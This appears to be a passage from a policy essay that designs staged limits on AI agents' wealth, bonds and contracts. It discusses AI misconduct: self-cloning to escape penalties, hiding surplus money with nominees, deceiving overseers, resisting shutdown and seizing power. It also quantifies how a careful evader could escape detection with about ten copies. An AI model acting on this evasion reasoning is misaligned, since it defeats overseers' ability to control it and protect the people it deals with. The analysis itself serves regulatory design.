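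On this view, a regulator could make the registered company responsible for debts, add up wealth by controller, and track technical faults by model version, without having to find the one true unit behind an AI. These three units would overlap, and the regulator would have to decide which one each rule applied to.

Leibo and colleagues also consider an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. An A-corp always has a human owner on record, but an unregistered AI might not. They suggest a court could seize such an AI's money or "arrest" its software, as courts do with ships. They also recommend a modern version of the Roman peculium, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business, which capped the owner's liability. For an AI, the fund would be registered capital or insurance, much like a bond.

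An AI that clones itself to escape a penalty has been compared to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. An authority could ban a sanctioned operator from creating new agents, or put every new one on probation. It could also hold the whole group responsible, as banking does when it makes sister banks share losses, and check the agent's supervisors and later agents from the same line more closely. Group responsibility discourages fresh starts, but it also penalises agents that did nothing wrong, so the authority should reserve it for those that could have prevented the harm or profited from it.

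The party bound by the limit may not need to be a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes Spanish investment funds and communities of property owners, which lack legal personality but have tax numbers and separate assets and can be sued. British authorised unit trusts are similar. An AI in this form could pay fines from a separate pool of money, but it would have duties without property of its own, and so less reason to care about a fine. Hernandez Delgado mentions a draft proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that would give the AI more reason to care. Trusted people would hold contract rights on its behalf and promise to pass on the benefits, although the AI couldn't enforce the promise.

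### Whether a new model inherits its predecessor's stage

A driving licence never passes to anyone else, so a son whose mother has thirty clean years on the road still starts on a learner's permit. A bank's charter survives a change of owner, but supervisors check the buyer first. Under the Federal Reserve's *State Member Bank* filing instructions, a buyer gives notice and the agency has 60 days to review it, or longer if it extends the period. After approval, the buyer has three months to complete the purchase, which the agency can extend to a year. A new bank that changes its business plan with permission similarly keeps its place in the three-year period.

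Replacing the model in an AI company resembles both cases. The company keeps its owner, contracts and bond, as a bank does. But the model that made its decisions is gone, as if a bank had replaced its entire staff over a weekend.

If every new model starts at the first stage and each stage lasts a year, a company that replaces its models every six months never reaches the second stage unless it keeps an outdated model. But a developer can exploit a rule that lets the new model inherit everything, by building up the record with a cautious model and then replacing it with a reckless one.

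The Federal Reserve has faced a similar question about whether an old examination still counts. *Examinations of Insured Depository Institutions Prior to Membership or Merger* (2015) covers banks that want to join the Federal Reserve System. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015) lists conditions for skipping a new safety examination. The bank's last full examination must have closed less than nine months before the application, with a management rating of 1 or 2. The bank must not have materially changed its business model since then, or plan to in the next four quarters, and its assets must be growing by less than 25 percent a year.

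An AI authority could similarly still accept a recent record after a minor update, if the company wasn't also expanding quickly. Hernandez Delgado suggests that material retraining should trigger a new compliance review. To decide what is material, the authority could have the old and new versions redo the same 1,000 past decisions and count how often they differ. This would catch ordinary changes in judgement, but not a rare fault or deliberate deception.

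For a larger change, the authority could count the old record at a discount. Suppose the old model completed 3,000 transactions without a failure, and the authority counts each as a tenth of a transaction by the new model. The new model starts with the equivalent of 300 clean transactions, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 percent. After 700 clean transactions of its own, the total reaches 1,000 and the bound falls to 0.3 percent. The one-tenth weight is a guess, but the authority could adjust it as it learned how closely new models' failure rates match those of their predecessors. The discount makes sense only for accidental failures, because one model's honesty is poor evidence of another's.

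Inheritance also affects the old model's incentives. If a model expects its developer to replace it in six months, the prospect of a higher limit in three years gives it little reason to behave unless it cares what happens to the company afterwards. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to care about their companies, because companies whose AIs do should outcompete the others. This is speculative, and competition may not have time to produce such AIs before the first limits rise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly to give them less reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this won't help if the agent that cares about surviving is an instance or a group of instances, because saving the weights doesn't save its memory or its task.

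A bad record should carry over to a new model more fully than a good one, or a company could escape its record by changing models. But replacing a faulty model may be the repair the authority wants, just as Waymo has to fix its software before California lifts the freeway ban. The company could therefore stay at the tighter limit until the new model passes tests for the old one's fault. It would still owe the people the old model harmed.

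## A worked staged limit for an AI's wealth and activity

The regime below combines the parts described so far into one set of rules for an AI holder. All the numbers are untested illustrations, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Several invented holders then serve as test cases to find where the rules fail.

### Entry and the three stages

An AI enters by registering an entity, finding a human guarantor and posting a bond. Requiring a human guarantor changes little in practice. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes blockchains as a foundation for trade by AI agents, points out that an agent can't use ordinary financial services unless a legal entity sponsors it. Even a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls for registration to identify the owner or controller ultimately responsible for each AI agent, and the register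 here would do the same.

The guarantor posts the first bond and vouches for what the entity tells the register. She doesn't promise to cover every loss, because hardly anyone would agree to that for software they can't fully predict. From the second stage, the AI must replace her money with its own. *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, argues that fines deter an AI only if it has assets to lose, and it loses very little when the fine comes out of someone else's bond.

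The holder's bond must equal at least 8% of its assets, the same ratio as for a new American bank. Unlike a bank, the holder can't raise its asset ceiling just by adding money. If it could, a rich holder could post $800,000 on the first day and skip two stages. The bond sits in an account that the authority controls and doesn't count toward the ceiling.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
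| Bond | $8,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Ceiling on assets | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Largest single contract | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Barred work | Lending, long guarantees, anything that could injure someone | Long guarantees, anything that could injure someone | Anything that could injure someone, unless a human approves each step |
| Supervisor's review | Every contract, before signing | One contract in ten, after signing | One contract in 100, after signing |
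| Minimum time | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Clean, independently checked transactions | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The bond covers the complete failure of four of the largest contracts. If 300 checked transactions show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the rule of three. The supervisor checks a smaller share of contracts at each stage, so reaching 300 checks takes about 3,000 contracts in the second stage and 30,000 in the third. A holder that signs few contracts could pay for extra checks.

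A holder can continue the attempt after a failure, but needs more checked transactions to support the same 1 percent bound, about 475 in total with one failure and about 630 with two. This applies only to failures that the holder reports and pays for.

At every stage, the holder also has the duties that Salib and Goldstein propose: it may not buy weapons or political influence, or make itself more capable without human oversight. If it exceeds a ceiling, does barred work or hides a failure, it immediately drops one stage. A holder in the first stage must instead stop signing contracts. The holder can appeal to a reviewer who works for neither its guarantor nor the authority. After the third stage, the ceiling and the reviews end, but the $800,000 bond stays.

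### Money above the ceiling

A holder that starts with $10,000 and doubles its money every month passes $100,000 after a little over three months, with almost three months of the first stage left. Ordinary businesses don't grow this fast. A holder that earned 20 percent a year would need more than 12 years to get there, and the limit would probably never affect it.

The authority has to decide what happens to the surplus. Ordering the holder to stop earning would deprive customers of a supplier for no safety benefit. Letting the holder spend the surplus would pay for favours and prepaid services that don't appear on a balance sheet. Giving it to the guarantor would reward her for overlooking breaches.

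Confiscation is worse still. Salib and Goldstein recall that Portuguese inquisitors went after the richest Jewish merchants to extort their wealth. Foreign traders couldn't recover loans from imprisoned debtors, so they grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. If the state regularly emptied an AI's accounts, the AI's customers and lenders would have a similar worry.

The least bad choice is a locked account in the holder's own name. A custodian invests the money in short-term government debt, and neither the holder nor its guarantor can spend it or borrow against it. The authority can touch it only to pay people the holder has harmed. The account can also fund the next bond. The holder then fares as follows, if it keeps doubling whatever it is allowed to use:

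| End of month | Stage | Wealth with no limit | Assets in use | Locked account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $80,000 | $80,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | 1 | $160,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 6 | 1 | $640,000 | $100,000 | $260,000 |
| 8 | 2 | $2.6 million | $1 million | $120,000 |
| 18 | 2 | $2.6 billion | $1 million | $10.1 million |
| 42 | 3 | More than all the wealth in the world | $10 million | $240 million |

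The ceilings hold, but the holder gets access to its locked savings at each step-up. It enters the third stage with $10.4 million after paying for the larger bond, which puts it at the new ceiling on the first day, so no one sees how it handles amounts between the old ceiling and the new one. At release it gets $240 million overnight.

The authority could instead unlock $1 million a month, which would take 20 years. An AI that values each month's money at 99 percent of the previous month's would value that stream at about $91 million. It would therefore lose more than 60 percent of the value of its savings, which weakens its reason to keep the peace. A faster schedule reduces that loss but gives the authority less time to react. Whatever the pace, the authority should publish the schedule before the first deposit.

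The holder could also control more than its ceiling allows by managing other people's money. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a man who lets his AI spouse decide what to spend on raising a child, and warns that the line between managing someone's property and holding your own can quickly disappear. A holder with $100,000 of its own and full discretion over $50 million of clients' money has the influence of someone who owns $50 million. The ceiling should count any money the AI can move without asking.

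### A thousand copies

If one controller registers a thousand copies and the authority doesn't notice the connection, each copy can hold $100,000, for a total of $100 million. The copies have posted $8 million in bonds, so the 8 percent ratio still holds, but the ceiling has failed. The record has failed too, because a thousand copies of one model will probably make the same mistake at about the same time.

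A common-control rule would make the copies share one allowance, if the authority can find them. Suppose its auditors have a 2 percent chance each year of working out who controls any given entity, and that one discovery exposes the whole group. A group of *n* copies then goes undetected for a year with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 percent for ten copies, 13 percent for a hundred, and about two in a billion for a thousand.

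Large groups are therefore much easier to catch than small ones, and a careful evader would stop at about ten copies. Ten copies can together hold $1 million, the second-stage ceiling, without a second-stage record, which is a tolerable amount of evasion. However, the calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of detecting the group. If a thousand copies all hide their controller in the same way and the method works, it works for all of them. The auditors would have to vary their methods and keep some of them secret.

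Tracing an entity's payments, hosting and passwords might take ten hours a year at $60 an hour. Holders with at most $100,000, including honest ones, would then pay $600 a year.

The authority could issue the allowance as a digital token, which the holder gives up when it signs a contract and gets back when the contract ends. This would stop a holder from exceeding its limit by signing several contracts at once. Scottish law already recognises property of roughly this kind. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, under which a digital asset must come from a system that prevents anyone from making the same transaction with it twice. However, every contract would have to wait for the ledger that tracks the tokens, and a fault in the ledger would stop every AI holder from trading.

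Copies that never register post no bond. If blockchains let them hold money without a human or a company, as *The Agent Economy* proposes, the entry test becomes much less effective.

### A loss that appears after release

Suppose a holder earns ordinary returns and has nothing in a locked account. In the third stage, it sells heating-system software to 500 landlords for $40,000 each, with a five-year guarantee. Two years after the software's release, a fault ruins the boilers and costs each landlord $20,000. The holder has already spent its money, so the landlords share an $800,000 bond, which covers 8% of their $10 million loss.

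The bond failed because it was sized to the holder's assets, while the risk came from the holder's promises. The authority could hold back 10 percent of each sale until the guarantee ends, which would add $2 million and raise the recovery to 28 cents on the dollar. If the business could have earned 20 percent a year on that money and the custodian pays 4 percent, the holdback costs $320,000 a year, or 8 percent of sales over five years.

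Insurance would be much cheaper. If the chance of such a fault is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer charging twice that for full cover would take 1 percent of sales. But an insurer needs to know the chance of a fault, and nobody has the figures for AI holders. The first holders would probably have to accept holdbacks, and the results would give insurers data for setting premiums.

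The holder may have moved its money to a sister company instead of spending it. Arbel and colleagues cite the American law on voidable transfers, which lets creditors recover property that a debtor gave away to keep it from them. That helps if the creditors can identify the recipient and it still has the money.

A holder with a planned closing date is a harder case because it knows which contract is its last and has less reason to perform that one well. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model needs a game with no fixed number of rounds. The bond and the holdbacks should therefore stay in place after the holder closes, until its last guarantee expires.

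Brensing sets out a procedure for closing an AI-run company. The human-controlled holding company takes direct control and discloses the company's activities, decisions and finances. It then distributes the remaining assets according to the company's stated purpose and publishes the reasons for closing. He doesn't say what priority people with unexpired guarantees would have. Their claims should be met before any assets go to the stated purpose, or an AI could choose a purpose that benefited its friends.

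### A step-down by mistake

Automatic step-downs are fast, but they also penalize innocent holders. If a monitoring system wrongly flags an honest holder in one month out of 200, the chance of at least one false alarm over the 42 months is 19 percent. A holder that falls from the third stage to the second would have to sell up to $9 million of assets. If it sold $9 million of assets in a hurry for 10 percent less than they were worth, it would lose $900,000, which is more than its whole bond.

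A better step-down would apply the lower limit to new contracts at once and let existing ones run out. As they ended, money above the lower ceiling would go into the locked account. A reviewer would decide any appeal within 30 days, and a holder that won would get its stage back with the lost time credited. A guilty holder would keep performing its old contracts for a while, so the authority would need the power to stop those too when the work could injure someone.

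Brensing separates violations that suspend the AI's autonomy immediately, such as crimes and security breaches, from problems that start an investigation, such as repeated complaints or too little revenue. The distinction is useful here because checking whether the AI has exceeded a ceiling takes only arithmetic, while assessing a complaint requires judgement. Shajari's system offers finer steps, such as lowering a trading agent's limits, requiring human approval or restricting the agent to making recommendations.

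Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties could make it impossible for AIs to trade productively. They add that harsh penalties burden unusually competent actors less, because those actors can comply more easily. This is true only if the penalties fall on real breaches, since competence doesn't protect an AI from being penalized over a false alarm.

### Capping income, computing power or market share

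A ceiling on income would stop wealth from compounding. If a holder could earn at most $100,000 a year from all sources, it would gain at most $1 million in ten years, however good its investments were. But a holder could easily avoid the ceiling by asking customers to pay next year, or by keeping its profit in assets that rise in value and never selling them. A holder that reached its limit in March would also have no reason to work until January.

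Published proposals for an AI income cap are hard to find. The nearest may be Brensing's rule that the AI's company must pay out half its net profits. Under it, the holder that doubled its money every month would grow by 50 percent a month and take 5.7 months to reach $100,000 instead of 3.3. The half paid out would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for recognising artificial entities, while the company would keep the rest for stability and "capability expansion". The holder's duties would rule out the advocacy, and would also rule out the expansion if no human oversaw it.

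A tax would be gentler than a cap, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a government could tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless. They think governments have a reason to hold back, because losing the benefits of trade would hurt both sides. Governments rarely tax foreign companies that heavily, even though those companies can't vote.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal Larsen and colleagues made this year for countries to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and computing power. Companies would buy permits at auction and could trade them freely, and the revenue would fund a dividend for every citizen. Evasion would be harder than under a tax because companies would have to buy permits before building anything, particularly if inspectors watched the zones closely.

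This cap deals with copying better than any other, because every copy needs its own share of chips. It might also help keep the peace, because on Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs have more reason to keep hiring people when they are short of chips than when they are short of energy.

But it limits only the industry as a whole, so a single rich holder could outbid everyone else for the permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that ownership would stay concentrated even though everyone received some of the proceeds. A limit on each holder's share of the permits would be a natural addition. The authority would also have to lower the total as software improved. If the work each chip could do tripled every year, the same number of chips would do 27 times as much after three years.

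A ceiling on market share limits how much customers depend on one AI, which a dollar ceiling does not. A third-stage holder with $10 million would be a minor figure in greeting cards, but it could own the entire business of servicing one type of hospital ventilator. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* asks whether AIs could together hold enough assets to move markets, sway politics or withhold resources from people. Its approach is far stricter than a market-share ceiling. It suggests that until society agrees on what AIs may do with money, current law can reasonably go no further than letting them spend a limited sum on someone's behalf.

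Since 1994, American law has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10 percent of the country's deposits, but a bank may pass 10 percent by winning customers. A similar rule for AIs would let a good one grow but prevent it from buying rivals to pass the limit. The authority would have to define each market and add together the shares of AIs that acted alike, because twenty separate AIs with 5 percent each would otherwise control a whole market without any of them coming near the limit.

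The asset ceiling is probably the easiest limit to operate in a first regime, because banks and registries can count most of what a holder owns. A limit on computing power would be the best backup, since it would also cover AIs that never registered.

### Harm larger than any bond

Suppose a third-stage holder does work that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a safer method that costs $20,000 is worth buying. But the holder can lose at most its $10 million of assets and its $800,000 bond, so its expected loss is only $1,080 a year, and it won't pay $20,000 to avoid that. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Raising the bond to $1 billion would solve this problem, but it would exclude nearly everybody.

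Many small holders could also cause a large loss together even if each obeyed its limits. Brensing cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes without any human intending it. Regulators responded with automatic trading pauses for individual shares. An AI authority could likewise pause new contracts of one kind when failures suddenly rose across all holders.

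Banks have two further protections, deposit insurance and orderly resolution. Every insured bank helps fund the insurance. In a resolution, the FDIC takes over a failed bank, often on a Friday evening, and usually sells it to a healthy one so that customers can use their accounts on Monday.

An insurance fund for AI harm would fill slowly. If 10,000 AI holders with $1 million each paid 0.1 percent of their assets a year, the fund would collect $10 million annually and need a century to cover one $1 billion accident. American nuclear reactor owners instead each buy private insurance, and after a serious accident anywhere they all contribute up to a fixed sum per reactor. Under a similar arrangement, each of the 10,000 AI holders would owe $100,000 after a $1 billion accident, a tenth of its assets. Holders would have a reason to report one another's recklessness, but a careful holder would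 resent the bill, and the payment could ruin a financially weak one.

Insuring deposits is also easier than covering harm from an AI, because depositors chose to deal with their bank and can't lose more than their balances. An AI may harm strangers, and its accounts don't limit how many.

Resolution carries over better. The authority would take the company's digital keys, stop new signatures, pay for the servers and transfer the contracts to another holder. The replacement would have to run a different model, because one with the same weights would probably have the same fault. Each holder could file a transfer plan when it enters and rehearse it once a year. Without a rehearsal, nobody would know whether another system could run the hospital's software by Monday. Filing and rehearsing the plan would take staff time and require a fee to the standby.

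No fund can compensate for mass deaths or for an AI that seizes power. To deter an AI from seizing power, Salib and Goldstein suggest defences that would make an attack worse for the AI. They argue that even an imperfect switch for shutting down a dangerous AI would help, because the AI couldn't be sure the switch would fail. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the world's production of the most advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs far more than people. They call these ideas sketches. Either system would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the second would do considerable economic damage if it were triggered by accident.

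When the worst plausible harm from an activity exceeds the holder's bond and insurance, the staged limit can only block the activity. A sensible rule would forbid it, at any stage and after release, unless a human approves each step. The authority would have to estimate the worst plausible harm, and its estimates would often be wrong. Erring on the cautious side would exclude some useful work in medicine, energy and transport, where a capable AI might do the most good.

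### Whether a cap invites evasion and resentment

Advocates of AI rights would object that a cap recreates the problem it is meant to solve. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs have a reason to deceive the people in charge of them when honesty could get them shut down or modified. A cap gives AIs a similar reason to hide their money. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Assadi said that AIs should be free to refuse tasks, earn wages and own anything a human can, including land, shares and bonds. Assadi's essay compares AIs without rights to slaves, and notes that slave revolts led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. A limit that applies only to AIs could give them a shared grievance, even if each AI found the amount acceptable.

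AIs have nothing now, so the cap would allow them more than they have. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, some freedom to accumulate resources might make offers of money or free time more appealing to an AI. Even $100,000 would give it something to bargain for. Salib and Goldstein say that granting rights early sends a believable signal, because people give up profits they could have taken by force. An early first stage would send a weaker signal. *Consider granting AIs freedom* says that controlling AIs and giving them rights can complement each other.

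Part of the grievance would disappear if the limit depended on traits instead of on being an AI. The authority could apply it to any company that has no track record and whose decision-maker can be copied, and exempt an AI that demonstrably can't be copied. Human founders of banks already accept similar limits. AIs would still run almost all the companies covered, so the change would do more to satisfy an AI that objects to arbitrary treatment than one that objects to being poor.

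An AI's incentive to evade the limit depends partly on the returns it can expect. Suppose it hides money with a human nominee who has a 20 percent chance each year of keeping it, and the money otherwise earns 20 percent. Then $100 hidden today is worth $96 on average after a year, compared with $104 in the locked account at 4 percent. An AI with ordinary investments does better by declaring its surplus, provided it trusts the authority to return the money. If the authority confiscated the surplus, the AI would do much better by hiding it.

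The AI that doubles its money every month would turn the same $100 into about $410,000 in a year if the nominee stayed honest. A one-in-five risk of theft wouldn't deter it, and no custodian could pay enough interest to match that growth. The locked account keeps slow-growing AIs honest, but the authority would have to catch the fast-growing ones through audits and limits on computing power.
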